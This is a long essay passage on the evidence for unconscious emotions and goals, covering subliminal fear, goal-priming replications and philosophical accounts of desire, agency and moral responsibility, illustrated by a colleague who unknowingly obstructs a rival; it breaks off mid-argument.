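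One easily overlooked problem is that the order of the shocks is often partly predictable. Experimenters often avoid giving more than two shocks in a row, or more than two trials in a row without a shock, so a shock is more likely than usual after a trial without one. Participants can learn this pattern and start sweating at the right times without having any idea what the pictures are.

The cut-off for awareness can matter just as much. In one study that Mertens and Engelhard discuss, eight of ten participants counted as unaware under the researchers' rule, but only four would have under a more cautious one.

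Lipp, Kempnich and colleagues (2014) reported in *Fear Conditioning to Subliminal Fear Relevant and Non Fear Relevant Stimuli* that people learned to react to hidden pictures of wallabies as well as snakes, which makes it less likely that the learning depends on a special sensitivity to ancient dangers. But many of the other studies had problems, so one positive result does little to change the overall assessment.

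This literature is also less relevant to unfelt fear than it may seem. In these studies, "unaware" means unaware of the link between the picture and the shock. A participant who sweats when a hidden picture of a wallaby appears may feel nervous without knowing why. To find out whether the fear was unfelt, experimenters would have to ask participants what they felt at that moment. It would also make sense to let participants learn the link while the picture is visible and hide the picture only afterwards, since nobody disputes that people can learn to fear something they can see. Mertens and Engelhard excluded such studies because they were interested in how people acquire fear.

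The evidence that hidden emotional faces affect the brain is better. *Subliminal Emotional Faces Elicit Predominantly Right-Lateralized Amygdala Activation* combined results from 22 publications, covering 796 participants, and found that the amygdala responds to such faces, mostly on the right side. LeDoux would call this part of a defensive response, not fear.

Few suitable studies have tested people who already have phobias, though their strong fears might seem to make them more promising subjects. *Systematic Review of Studies on Subliminal Exposure to Phobic Stimuli* screened 13,174 records and found only 26 studies that qualified. Most of the others had not fully hidden the pictures or had not used pictures of what people feared.

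In 2018, Vincent Taschereau-Dumouchel and colleagues treated people without showing them pictures. They used decoded neurofeedback, a technique in which a person gets a reward whenever a brain scanner detects a particular pattern of activity. *Computational methods in social neuroscience* explains that people learn to produce the pattern by trial and error, and don't need to know that their brain usually produces it when they see, for instance, a spider.

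*Current Status of Neurofeedback for Post-traumatic Stress Disorder* describes an earlier experiment that reduced people's bodily reactions to a stimulus they had learned to associate with something unpleasant. To find the right pattern of brain activity, the researchers first had to show people the stimulus repeatedly, which would be a drawback for patients who were already afraid of it. Taschereau-Dumouchel and colleagues avoided this by working out the pattern from other people's brains. Participants who were afraid of certain animals then had weaker bodily responses to the animal whose pattern had earned them rewards, although they never had to look at it during the training.

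This result is striking, but it concerns an unconscious way of *changing* a fear response. A dentist's anaesthetic also changes pain by a process that patients know nothing about, but that doesn't show the pain was unconscious. People who are afraid of spiders usually know they are. The experiment would support unfelt fear only if some of them had bodily signs of fear with no better explanation and felt no fear when they looked for it.

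### Choosing cocaine without noticing it

Some of the most suggestive evidence comes from people who use drugs. Marian Fischman and Richard Foltin let experienced cocaine users choose between injections of cocaine and of salt water. At a very low dose, the users said the cocaine felt no different from the salt water, but they chose the cocaine more often.

The cocaine study has some advantages over the drinking study. The volunteers knew what cocaine feels like, so they were well placed to recognise its effects. They also made the same choice repeatedly, so a slight preference was more likely to be detected than with a single glass of fruit drink. Winkielman and colleagues list research on drug users among the reasons some scientists came to believe in unconscious emotional reactions.

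But a preference is not necessarily an emotion. The drug may have made the volunteers more likely to repeat whatever they had just done, much as a laboratory rat learns to press a lever. Or the volunteers might have felt something too faint to report. If the result is right, it shows that people can be drawn towards something without noticing its effect on them, which is closer to unconscious desire than to unconscious joy.

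The experiments on emotion make it plausible that a pleasant or unpleasant stimulus can affect what people want or choose without their reporting any change in how they feel. The evidence consists of a few small studies, and the drinking results need independent replication. None of the experiments produced an unfelt state that anyone could recognise as anger, guilt or resentment. Perhaps none could, because a face shown for 16 milliseconds is unlikely to make someone resentful. Ruth's friends would therefore have to rely on what they know about her rather than on these experiments.

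### Giving people a goal with a word puzzle

Research on unconscious goals began with more confident claims. In a well-known 2001 paper, John Bargh and colleagues gave people a word-search puzzle. Some people's puzzles included words such as "win", "compete", "succeed" and "achieve", while others had neutral words, such as "carpet" and "river". Everyone then did three more word searches, and those who had found the achievement words did better. Bargh and colleagues concluded that the words had given people the goal of doing well without their knowing it.

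Bargh and colleagues tested whether reading achievement words such as "succeed" gave participants a goal or merely brought the idea of success to mind. If it only brought the idea to mind, the effect should fade after a few minutes. But people tend to pursue a goal more strongly the longer it goes unfulfilled. When the researchers made some participants wait five minutes before the later puzzles, the effect more than doubled. In further experiments, they reported that people who had seen achievement words were more likely to persist when they met an obstacle and to return to a task after an interruption.

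Ruud Custers and Henk Aarts proposed a mechanism for this in 2010. They treat a goal as an outcome that the brain represents, such as a finished puzzle. Experience links the outcome to actions that have produced it, and often to feelings of reward. When a word brings the outcome to mind, it prepares those actions. If the outcome also has pleasant associations, the brain treats it as worth some effort, and the person works harder for it without needing to make a conscious decision. On this account, a word should affect only people who already value the outcome. The account would also explain why hidden faces affect only thirsty people's drinking, if that finding holds.

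Even if Bargh's results are right, his participants may not have had an unconscious *goal*. They could see the achievement words, and they presumably knew that they were trying to find words in the later puzzles. They may have consciously tried harder without realising that the first puzzle had prompted them to, in which case the goal was conscious and only its cause went unnoticed.

Harris, Coburn and colleagues (2013), in *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects*, tried to repeat two of the experiments. To keep the experimenter from influencing the results, they had each participant draw a folded, taped puzzle from a box and solve it alone, so the experimenter did not know who had which words. The first attempt included 98 people after a few exclusions. Those given achievement words found an average of 17.8 words in the later puzzles, and those given neutral words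 found 19.4. In the second attempt, 66 people waited five minutes before the later puzzles, and both groups averaged 19.3.

The two replication attempts were reasonable tests of the original claim. The effect in Bargh's first experiment was about 0.7 standard deviations. If the true effect were that large, the first attempt had a 93% chance of finding it and the second an 80% chance. Both could easily have missed a much smaller effect. Combining Bargh's first experiment with the first attempt to repeat it gives an estimate of 0.16 standard deviations, with a margin of error from −0.14 to 0.46.

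Bargh, who reviewed the paper, suggested that the experimenter's absence from the room might matter. Harris and colleagues reply that other researchers have reported goal priming over the internet, where no experimenter is in the room either. They also point out a possible flaw in the original experiments, which seem to have used only one puzzle for each condition. If the achievement puzzle happened to contain many diagonal words and the later puzzles did too, people could have benefited from the practice. The repeats used five versions of each puzzle to avoid this. But Harris and colleagues did not try to repeat the experiments on persistence and interruption, which look most like tests of having a goal.

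### Brands and the average priming effect

In 1957 the advertising researcher James Vicary used made-up results to claim that flashing brand names during a film had made people buy more popcorn and cola. But several more recent studies reported that hidden brand names do influence the choices of people who are hungry or thirsty, as Custers and Aarts would predict.

At a conference in 2024, Huestegge reported an attempt to repeat this in *Effects of subliminal brand priming on subsequent consumer choice*. In the first experiment, 230 people with high or low thirst saw either a subliminal drink brand or a similar meaningless word. Some of the results suggested that the brand might have influenced their choice of drink. Huestegge then tested 146 more people, all made as thirsty as the experiment allowed, and found no effect. A first experiment with several conditions and outcomes often produces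 an interesting result by chance, so it was sensible to run a second before believing the result.

The broadest recent meta-analysis, *Priming Behavior* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2023), combines 351 studies in which people came across words (such as "go" or "church") or pictures in passing, and researchers then measured what they did. These words and pictures are called primes. The average effect was 0.37 standard deviations, which means that a randomly chosen person who had seen the primes would show more of the predicted behaviour than one who had not about 60% of the time. A narrower review, *An updated meta-analysis of the primed goal-organizational behaviour relationship*, puts the average effect of achievement primes at 0.44, based on 43 results.

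If researchers publish their successes but not their failures, averages like these will show an effect even where there is none. *Publication bias and low power in field studies on goal priming* raises this worry about experiments outside the laboratory. Dai and colleagues checked for publication bias in several ways and concluded that the effect was stable. But Replication Index's *Priming* (2026) points out that one of their corrections reduces the average to 0.29. An experiment needs nearly 190 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, and many of the classic priming experiments had between 20 and 40.

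According to the same critique, the preregistered studies in the meta-analysis had an average effect of only about 0.02. Only three of the 224 reports were preregistered, so that figure could be misleading. But Dai and colleagues mention a similar pattern in an earlier review of money priming, where both published and unpublished studies showed a significant effect but preregistered ones did not. Researchers who preregister a study can't change their plans halfway through, so their weaker results make it reasonable to suspect that the other averages are too high.

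The meta-analysis also provides little evidence about unconscious goals because most of its results came from words or pictures that people could see. According to Replication Index, these made up 84% of the results, and only 38% came from studies that carefully questioned participants afterwards about what they had noticed. People can respond to things they see without pursuing an unconscious goal, as someone might when they walk past a bakery and buy a bun.

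Dai and colleagues found some support for a mechanism like the one Custers and Aarts describe. In studies that lowered the value of a behaviour, words closely connected with it had less effect. But by Replication Index's count, 89% of the studies did not vary how much people valued the goal, so this result rests on a small part of the evidence.

Some kinds of priming are not in doubt. People recognise the word "nurse" faster after reading "doctor", and Harris and colleagues note that researchers have repeated this sort of result many times. Some evidence also suggests that hidden words can influence more complicated behaviour. Winkielman and Gogolushko mention work in which flashing a word such as "bet" affected decisions to gamble, and say that at least some effects of this kind seem to be reliable. But a word can make betting come to mind more easily without giving anyone the aim of betting.

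The experimental evidence for unconscious goals is weaker than the early papers suggested. Cues that people see in passing probably affect their behaviour sometimes, but no one has shown that a particular word reliably gives people a goal they don't know they have. People can certainly pursue a goal without thinking about it, as when a driver gets home while planning dinner, but the driver would say "I'm going home" if a passenger asked. Ruth, however, would deny wanting Colin to fail. Researchers hardly ever asked participants during a task what they were trying to do, so most of these experiments can't show whether participants were like the driver or like Ruth.

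Bargh's experiments on obstacles and interruptions could be developed into a better test. Researchers could interrupt people, ask them what they want to achieve, and see whether they then resume pursuing a goal they have just sincerely denied having.

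## When an unconscious goal belongs to the agent

Suppose Ruth wants Colin to do badly in his new job but doesn't know it. She never thinks about this goal and would deny having it, so it isn't obvious what could make it true that she has it. Even if she does, she may not be the one acting on it. People say "I wasn't myself" after a drunken row, and Ruth might want to say the same about her month of lost messages.

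### Four accounts of what a goal is

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory equates desiring something with being disposed to act. In its usual version, you desire an outcome if you are disposed to do whatever you *believe* is likely to bring it about. Without the reference to belief, the theory would imply that a woman with a stutter wants to stutter, because she is disposed to. You can have a desire without feeling anything, and without acting on it, since you might be asleep or want something else more. Pettit's *Desire* (1998) describes a similar approach, which identifies desire by its role, alongside belief, in producing action.

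The philosopher Dennis Stampe found a problem with the repaired version. A tennis player believes that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault, and the thought makes him so nervous that he serves that way. He is disposed to do what he believes will produce a double fault, but he doesn't want one. Similarly, if Ruth is terrified of seeming bitter, and believes that losing another of Colin's messages would make her look it, she may get so flustered over his messages that she loses them. Some philosophers reply that a desire is a state whose *function* is to produce action, whereas the player's belief doesn't have the function of causing double faults. This deals with the tennis player, but to apply it to Ruth we would have to know the function of whatever state leads her to lose the messages.

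Psychologists more often think of a goal as an inner representation that directs behaviour. In *The Selfish Goal* (2014), Julie Huang and John Bargh define goals as "mental representations of desired end-states". Nanay objects in *Unconscious Goals* that this definition covers two different things. If you are hungry, you might have the specific goal of eating the slice of chocolate cake in front of you, or the unspecific goal of filling your stomach somehow. Nanay prefers to explain behaviour by unspecific goals. Wanting to eat something does not make you act until you also represent something as edible, such as a cake in a café window, and either the want or the representation can be unconscious.

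If Ruth's goal were only to lose this slip of paper, she would have no reason to do anything else to Colin once it was gone. But losing the slip is just one of many ways to pursue her goal if that goal is for him to do badly.

The main objection to this account is that something can pursue an aim that nothing inside it represents. The philosopher Daniel Dennett tells of a programmer who remarked that a rival's chess program thought it should get its queen out early. Knowing this was useful when playing against the program, but the code contained no such instruction. The early queen moves came from many other rules working together. Ruth's opposition to Colin might also come from many small tendencies, without anything in her representing his failure.

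Dennett's own account, in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), is about prediction. To take the intentional stance towards Ruth, her friends would:

1. treat her as rational
2. work out what she ought to believe, given what she has seen and heard
3. work out what she ought to want, given her needs and history
4. predict that she will do whatever best serves those wants if those beliefs are true.

If people can predict a woman's behavior reliably only by supposing that she wants Colin to fail, then she wants him to fail, and there is no deeper fact to discover. By contrast, supposing that a lectern wants to stay where it is doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't predict from its weight.

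Dennett argues that this doesn't make goals a mere convenience for observers, because the patterns are real. He imagines Martians who can predict every movement a stockbroker makes from physics alone. They would still not see that the broker could have placed the same order in countless other ways. This is a good argument, but it doesn't help when two explanations predict equally well. Perhaps Ruth wants Colin to fail, or perhaps she wants the managers to regret their decision and doesn't care about Colin. If both explanations predicted everything she would ever do, Dennett would have to say that there is no fact about which is true, though many people will feel that there must be one.

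Searle (1990), in *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science*, bases an argument on this kind of difference. Someone can want water without wanting H₂O, even though water is H₂O, because we want things under one description or aspect and not another. Searle calls this the "aspectual shape" of a mental state and thinks we can make sense of it only through consciousness. He concludes that an unconscious state can be about something only if it could in principle become conscious, a claim he calls the Connection Principle. Smith (1999), in *John Searle*, explains that this makes unconscious states only "derivatively mental", since they count as mental because they can produce conscious ones.

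Ruth's goal would meet this condition if she could come to realise what she wants. Searle was objecting to rules of language and vision that cognitive scientists postulate and that nobody could ever notice following.

The problem is the phrase "in principle". Searle allows that people with a blockage in the brain might want water without ever being able to become conscious of wanting it. On his view they still want it, because they are in the same brain state that makes the rest of us conscious of wanting water. Critics reply that we can just as easily imagine people who are conscious of the rule for pronouncing "ng" differently in "singer" and "finger". By the same reasoning, the rest of us have a blockage and our use of the rule is mental, which is a result Searle wanted his principle to exclude. González-Castán, in *The Connection Principle and the Classificatory Scheme of Reality*, argues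 that Searle's theory gives no coherent picture of unconscious states.

I don't need to be able to say which of these accounts is right to find out a good deal about Ruth.

 On any of them, someone with a goal should behave differently from someone with a mere habit, at least when circumstances change.

### Telling a goal from a habit

Researchers who study animals have the same problem, since a rat can't say what it is trying to do. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugary pellets and then, away from the lever, made some of the rats ill after eating the pellets. Back at the lever, which now delivered no pellets, those rats pressed less than the others. Pressing had never made them ill, so they seem to have been doing it to get the pellets. In a later experiment, Adams gave rats much more training first, and they kept pressing even though they no longer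 wanted the pellets, which psychologists call a habit. Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported in 2018 that five attempts to produce this effect of long training in people had failed, so a month of losing messages may not be enough to form a habit of this kind.

The experiment works because the goal and the habit produce the same behaviour until the outcome loses its value. Ruth's friends can look for similar changes. They need to rule out both a habit and a mere association, in which Colin's name is unpleasant to her and her attention moves away from it.

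| Change | If Ruth wants Colin to do badly | If it is a habit or an association |
|---|---|---|
| The office starts forwarding his messages automatically | She finds other ways to obstruct him | The harm stops, or continues only where she would be avoiding him anyway |
| A caller rings again because Colin never replied | She loses the second message too | She may well lose it too |
| Colin loses the post | She stops | She goes on losing his messages |
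| She learns that some messages are a nuisance to him | She starts delivering those | She goes on losing them |

Switching to a new method when the old one no longer works is good evidence of a goal, but how good depends on the method. If Ruth leaves Colin off meeting invitations, she might just dislike typing his name. Offering to brief him about a client and then giving him the wrong date would be stronger evidence, because someone who wanted to avoid him would not have made the offer. It would count against a goal if forwarding the messages ended the problem and Ruth passed up easy chances to make trouble for him.

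Persistence is weaker evidence of a goal than it seems. Habits also persist, often for longer, because they don't depend on achieving anything. Stopping after success is hard to interpret too. If Ruth stops once Colin has lost the job, she might have what she wanted, or she might feel sorry for him. She might also carry on because she wants him to do badly in his next job as well.

The best test is how Ruth responds to new information. Suppose the accounts department keeps ringing to ask Colin to help with a tedious audit, Ruth keeps losing the messages, and she then hears him say he is lucky they have stopped asking. If she wants to make his life harder, she should start passing these messages on. One lost message after that would not prove much, because she might not have made the connection. But if she could repeat what he said and still lost the audit messages for another month, it would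 be hard to maintain that she was losing them to hurt him.

Other theories of desire suggest further tests. Timothy Schroeder, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, thinks that to desire something is to use representations of it to drive a kind of unconscious learning from reward. On that view, Ruth should forget more often after her forgetting has embarrassed Colin, but not after it has made no difference. Galen Strawson links desire to pleasure, so on his view Ruth should be disposed to enjoy hearing that Colin's presentation went badly. Her friends could ask her about that, though people sometimes enjoy a rival's bad luck when they did nothing to cause it.

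Ruth could also fail some of the tests and still have the goal. Carruthers (2014) points out that when several goals are active at once, a person can act on a compromise that only partly satisfies each. If Ruth wants Colin to do badly but also wants to be a decent colleague, she might lose his lunch invitations and yet run down the corridor to tell him that his son is ill. That kindness doesn't show that she wishes him well at work. But if her friends explain every kindness as a compromise, they are no longer testing whether she has the goal.

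### Knowing what you are doing

Even if Ruth passes the tests and does have the goal, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe would have denied that Ruth was intentionally obstructing Colin. In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe argued that we know what we are intentionally doing without observing it. If you are shaking a bottle of medicine and someone asks why, you can give your reason without looking at your hand to find out that you are shaking it. But if you answer "I wasn't aware I was doing that", you reject the question, and what you did was not intentional under the description "shaking the bottle".

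The description matters because you can know what you are doing under one description but not under another. In one of Anscombe's examples, a man knows he is sawing a plank but not that it is Smith's plank. Similarly, Ruth knows she is putting down a piece of paper but not that she is making things difficult for Colin. She finds that out the way her friends did, by looking at the tally.

Donald Davidson objected that people can do things intentionally without knowing that they are doing them. He imagined a man pressing hard as he writes to make ten carbon copies. The man doesn't know whether the tenth copy is legible, but if it is, he has made ten copies intentionally. This is a good counterexample to the claim that we always know what we are intentionally doing. It gives less support to the view that Ruth is acting intentionally, because Davidson's man knows what he is *trying* to do.

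It may be better to accept Anscombe's use of "intentional" and ask what Ruth is missing. She can't say why she is obstructing Colin, and she can't reconsider doing so, decide that she has gone far enough, or feel ashamed and stop. Her goal guides what she does, but she can't decide whether to pursue it.

### A quarrel that nobody decided to have

David Velleman describes a slower case in *What Happens When Someone Acts?* (1992). He imagines meeting an old friend to settle a minor difference. The friend's offhand remarks provoke him, his replies get sharper, and they part in anger. Afterwards, he realises that in the weeks before the meeting his grievances had hardened into a resolution to end the friendship, and that this resolution made his replies so hurtful.

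This looks like an action on the usual philosophical account, because desires caused a decision and the decision caused the behaviour, without compulsion or accident. Yet Velleman thinks he could fairly say that "it was my resentment speaking, not I". The account describes states in him causing other states and then movements, but leaves out anything that *he* did.

Velleman needs to say what he would have added if he had ended the friendship himself. As Hussain explains, part of Velleman's complaint is that the standard model can't show how reasons guide people in forming intentions. A person can't act for a reason without believing it or grasping it in some similar way. In *The Possibility of Practical Reason*, Velleman proposes that action has an aim of its own, whatever else the agent is aiming at. *Replies to Discussion on The Possibility of Practical Reason* describes this aim as knowing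 what one is doing, which people achieve mainly by knowing what they are about to do.

This fits familiar experiences. If you walk into the kitchen and can't remember why, you usually stop until you know what you are doing there. In the quarrel, Velleman thought he was settling a difference, so his aim of understanding himself did not help steer him towards a break. Ruth likewise thinks she is clearing her desk. If she would stop once she saw what she was really doing, then her losing the messages depends on her not understanding what she is doing, and on Velleman's view this makes it less than a full action.

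Velleman's friend may find this less convincing. The grievances were Velleman's own, he had been collecting them for weeks, and they were about the person he was shouting at, so blaming his resentment would be a poor apology.

### Identifying with a motive

Harry Frankfurt offers a different test of whether a motive is the agent's own. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), he compares two drug addicts. Both want the drug, but the unwilling addict also wants not to be moved by that desire. When he takes the drug anyway, Frankfurt thinks he can meaningfully say that the force moving him is not his own. The willing addict is happy to be moved by the desire and would try to restore it if it faded. Frankfurt says this addict takes the drug of his own free will, though he couldn't have helped taking it.

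Ruth doesn't fit either description. She has never asked herself whether she wants this motive to move her, because she doesn't know about it. We might say she has already rejected it in general terms, since she would hate to be a spiteful person. But unlike the unwilling addict, who struggles and loses, she never gets the chance to resist.

Gary Watson objected more generally that a desire about a desire is only another desire, and it isn't clear why it should represent the whole person. If it needs the support of a still higher desire, there is no obvious place to stop. Frankfurt later suggested that people identify with a desire when they are satisfied with it, meaning that they have no interest in changing. That avoids the regress, but it is awkward in Ruth's case. She has no interest in changing her attitude to Colin, but only because she thinks there is nothing to change.

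Gorman's *The Minimal Approval Account of Attributability* proposes a weaker condition. Roughly, an act reflects on who someone is only if the process that leads to it disposes her to approve of her motive, at least slightly and on reflection. She needn't have actually reflected. For Ruth, then, it matters what she would think if she understood her motive. She might be appalled and find nothing to be said for it, or she might be appalled and still think that Colin deserved it a little for never telling her he was applying. On this account, the second response would make the lost messages hers in a way that the first would not. It may be difficult to tell which response is sincere, because a person who has just learned that she has been spiteful has good reason to sound appalled.

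Richard Moran, in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), considers what happens after someone discovers such an attitude. Normally, if you want to know whether you believe it will rain, you look at the sky, not into your own mind. Similarly, Ruth should be able to find out whether she resents Colin by considering whether he has wronged her. But a person in therapy may accept that she feels betrayed by someone and still conclude, when she considers whether that person betrayed her, that they did not. She knows about her feeling from good evidence, as her therapist does, and not by considering whether she was betrayed.

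If Ruth were in this position, she could manage her resentment much as she would a bad knee, by giving Colin's drafts to another reviewer and asking someone else to take his calls. But she couldn't give up the resentment by deciding that it was unjustified, because she already thinks so.

Moran is right that this is an uncomfortable way to know oneself. But that doesn't show that the attitude is less Ruth's own than her opinion that Colin did nothing wrong. When she considers whether he has wronged her, she may only be reporting what a good loser ought to think. If so, her friends' tally might be a better guide to her view of him.

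### Ownership without endorsement

A father is reading by a swimming pool. Whenever his daughter swims to the other end, he moves his chair to keep her in sight, but he is so absorbed in his book that he would be surprised to hear he had moved. He has not endorsed anything, but it would be odd to say that someone or something other than him was looking after his daughter.

Examples like this suggest that conscious endorsement is not what makes an act one's own. People may even disown motives that are their own. A woman whose parents taught her that ambition is unbecoming, for example, may sincerely disown her ambition, though it has shaped her whole career. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly therefore considers the whole person, not only the part that reflects, when judging whether an act is that person's own.

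Velleman doesn't defend this view, but in *Self to Self* (2020) he warns against confusing a person's self-image with what makes them the person they are. Losing a coherent self-image can make people say that they no longer know who they are, but they remain the same people. So the mismatch between Ruth's goal and her picture of herself as a good loser doesn't show that the goal belongs to anyone else.

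If endorsement isn't necessary, though, something else must distinguish a person's own goals from foreign ones. Freud's hypnotised patient carries out the doctor's order at the set time without knowing where the idea came from. The patient might even pass some of the tests for a goal, such as by finding another umbrella to open if someone had hidden the first. But the aim came from the doctor and may be unconnected to anything else the patient cares about. Ruth's goal, if she has one, comes from her ambition and her disappointment, and it would probably weaken if her own career improved. These connections seem a better reason to call the goal hers than anything she might say about it.

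### Whether goals act instead of people

In *The Selfish Goal*, Huang and Bargh make the more radical suggestion that goals are like genes, which biologists sometimes call selfish because they can spread at the expense of the organism carrying them. An active goal, conscious or not, changes what people notice and do in ways that promote the goal but may not serve their interests. The strongest goal dominates for a while and then another takes over, which is why people behave so inconsistently. On this model, Ruth might warmly congratulate Colin on the day of the announcement and lose his messages a week later because a different goal was dominant each time.

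The inconsistency is real, but the model lacks sufficient support. Part of the case for unconscious goals comes from priming experiments that other researchers have struggled to replicate. Nanay thinks the comparison with genes also encourages Huang and Bargh to treat goals as self-contained, when most of their own examples involve an unspecific goal that has no effect until it combines with other mental states.

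Moskowitz and Balcetis (2014), in *The conscious roots of selfless, unconscious goals*, argue that unconscious goals grow out of conscious choices about people's well-being. Ruth consciously competed with Colin for the post, and perhaps part of her has never stopped competing. If so, she originally chose the goal. Srinivasan (2014), in *Are there really autonomous "unconscious" goals that drive behavior?*, also doubts that unconscious goals operate on their own, and describes a hierarchy in which conscious intentions at the higher levels may activate the lower levels. This convincingly describes a driver who changes gear without thinking on the way home, but it fits Ruth less well because none of her conscious intentions seems to require Colin to fail.

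Even if Huang and Bargh were right about the psychology, it would not follow that goals act instead of people. They hold that conscious and unconscious goals work in similar ways, so if being driven by a goal meant that Ruth wasn't acting, she wouldn't be acting when she consciously applied for the promotion either. It makes more sense to say that being guided by goals is part of how we act, and then to ask which of those goals are ours.

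### No action, partial action and full action

Davidson describes a climber holding another man on a rope who realises that he could save himself by letting go. The thought so unnerves him that he loses his grip. His desire to be rid of the weight caused him to let go, but letting go was not something he did. Ruth's resentment could cause a lost message in the same way. Perhaps seeing Colin's name upsets her so much that she drops the pile of slips, and his falls behind the radiator. Her friends would be right that resentment explains what happened, but dropping the slips would not be an action.

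In another version, she slides the slip under some papers, does something similar when the office changes its system, and starts delivering Colin's messages when she learns that they annoy him. She has no idea that there is any pattern to this. It is far too well organised to be a mere accident, but she isn't in a position to supervise it. Velleman treats one of Freud's stories as a case of this kind. Freud's sister remarked that his inkstand spoiled the look of his desk. Later that day, he knocked its marble lid to the floor with a movement that seemed clumsy but missed every more valuable object nearby. Velleman thinks that if Freud was right about his own motive, the movement was purposeful but less than a full action. (A single broken lid could also have been bad luck for the inkstand.)

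If Ruth looked at the slip, thought "he can chase it himself" and left it where it was, that would clearly be a full action. Those who think ownership doesn't require awareness could say that the version with the papers is also fully hers, because it comes from things that matter to her and responds to what she knows.

Both sides seem to have a point, because "fully hers" can mean either that an act expresses what she cares about or that she controlled it. The lost messages may fully express Ruth's attitude to Colin even though she has poor control over them. This is also why it is tempting to agree with Velleman about the quarrel and with his friend about the apology.

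Ruth's reviews of Colin's drafts should be judged differently from the messages. When she writes "this paragraph is lazy", she chooses the words, knows they are harsh and could defend them if he complained. Criticising the draft is a full action on any theorist's account. But she may not know that she would have let the same paragraph pass if somebody else had written it.

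## Whether moral responsibility requires awareness

Suppose Ruth's friends are right. She resents Colin, her resentment has been making her neglect his messages, and she had no idea. When they show her the tally, she says, "But I didn't know." That is often a good excuse. If you serve peanuts to a guest whose allergy nobody mentioned, you are not to blame in the way you would be if you had known. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), philosophers usually hold that responsibility has two conditions, one about how much control the person had and the other about what the person knew.

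Ruth's ignorance is unusual, though, because it was about herself. The host lacked a fact about the guest, but Ruth knew whom the messages were for and that he needed them.

### What Levy's thesis requires

The philosopher Neil Levy thinks that this kind of ignorance can excuse people. In *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (2014), he defends the consciousness thesis, which is that an agent is morally responsible for an act only if they are conscious of some of the facts that give the act its moral significance. Caruso explains the thesis in *Précis of Neil Levy's Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (2015).

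The relevant facts are the ones that make the act good or bad, as the agent sees them. A thief who takes a bag from a woman he believes to be a poor widow is blameworthy even if she is rich and had thrown the bag away. Levy requires people to be conscious of the relevant facts under a suitable description. Knowing that you are pressing a button is not enough if you have no idea that it sets off a bomb. He doesn't require people to be conscious of everything that influences them, because then nobody would be responsible for anything.

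Levy calls information "conscious" when the person can easily bring it to mind, in response to many ordinary cues and without a leading question, and it is already shaping what the person does or thinks. This is close to access consciousness, and is not the same as being felt. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, similarly argues that a being with no feelings at all could act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it did, but treats access consciousness as "straightforwardly necessary". If Levy and Semler are right, whether Ruth is to blame depends little on whether an emotion can be unfelt. She might feel a pang at every message and still have an excuse if she couldn't reason from it.

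Levy is interested in whether people truly *deserve* praise or blame. He thinks awareness is necessary for that but not sufficient, and that luck prevents anyone from ever deserving either. He still defends the consciousness thesis, partly because he expects more people to accept it than would accept his view about luck, and their accepting it would spare some people unjust blame.

Ruth knows that the message she slides under some papers is for Colin, but she doesn't know that she treats his messages worse than other people's, or that she would like him to fail. Levy would therefore excuse her for spite. He could still hold her responsible for carelessness if she knew at the time that she was leaving the message where she would probably forget it.

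### Broadcasting, expression and control

Levy's argument starts from global workspace theory and runs roughly as follows.

1. When information becomes conscious, the brain broadcasts it to many systems that otherwise work separately.
2. Only broadcast information can be checked against the full range of a person's beliefs, values and goals.
3. An act expresses where a person stands only if the attitude behind it has gone through this check.
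4. A person controls the moral side of an act only by responding to the facts that make it good or bad, and this requires the same check.
5. So an act that comes from an unconscious attitude neither expresses the agent's stance nor is under the agent's control in the way responsibility requires.

Philosophers disagree about whether responsibility depends on expression or control, so Levy argues for his thesis on both views. He thinks either side should accept it.

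Levy's most dramatic example is Kenneth Parks, a Canadian who got up from his couch one night in 1987, drove 23 kilometres to his in-laws' house, strangled his father-in-law unconscious and stabbed his mother-in-law to death. The jury accepted that he was sleepwalking and acquitted him. Levy argues that Parks could drive while asleep because he was following "action scripts", chains of well-practised movements that each set off the next, as in changing gear. Scripts respond to a few familiar cues, such as the layout of the streets. But Parks wasn't conscious that he was stabbing an innocent person or that she was begging him to stop, so neither fact could prompt him to act on what he cared about.

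King and Carruthers (2022), in *Responsibility and Consciousness*, agree with Levy that Parks was not responsible, but they explain it differently. During sleepwalking, the brain areas that evaluate and decide are largely inactive, so Parks's values could not influence what he did. Ruth is awake and her values can influence what she does, so her case needs a separate argument even if Levy is right about Parks.

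Levy also says that unconscious processes produce rigid behaviour, but Ruth may not be rigid. She might find new ways to obstruct Colin when the office changes its system, and start delivering the messages that annoy him. Levy has a good answer to this. Ruth's knowledge of Colin is conscious, so it can guide her resentment. But since her resentment is not conscious, she can't check it against her belief that Colin won the post fairly or her wish not to be spiteful. She can therefore respond to reasons for choosing one way of hurting him over another without responding to her reasons for not hurting him.

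This seems to be the strongest part of Levy's case, and it depends on facts about Ruth. If she would still run to tell Colin that his son is ill, something is restraining her resentment, even though she doesn't know it needs restraining. Some of the checking that Levy says requires consciousness may then be happening without it. Scientists and philosophers disagree about how much of this is possible. Chandra Sripada argues that people can respond to reasons well enough without bringing everything together in the way Levy describes, and Mudrik and colleagues argue that unconscious processes can combine information too.

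Levy also excuses people who act on some unconscious attitudes because those attitudes may be mere associations with no moral content. A review in The Philosophers' Magazine objects that other unconscious attitudes are likely to have plenty of moral content. Resentment surely does, since it involves seeing someone as having wronged you.

### An argument that does not rely on brain science

Hatcher (2022), in *Blameworthiness, Control, and Consciousness*, reaches a conclusion like Levy's without taking sides on how the brain integrates information. He holds that people can be blameworthy only for responding to a reason they are conscious of. Acting *in spite of* a reason counts as responding to it.

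Hatcher changes the story of the thief to show why this matters. Zac now takes the bag only because of an unconscious desire to impress his dead father, who admired boldness. He believes that the owner is poor, but this only makes him hesitate. Hatcher thinks Zac is plainly blameworthy, and that Levy must excuse him because the fact Zac is conscious of doesn't guide his action. Levy could perhaps reply that if the belief makes Zac hesitate, it is shaping his thinking, which is enough on at least one of Levy's formulations.

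Hatcher's argument is this:

1. People are blameworthy only for responding to a reason that is active in their minds, whether or not they are conscious of it. He calls this minimal control.
2. Only persons can be blameworthy.
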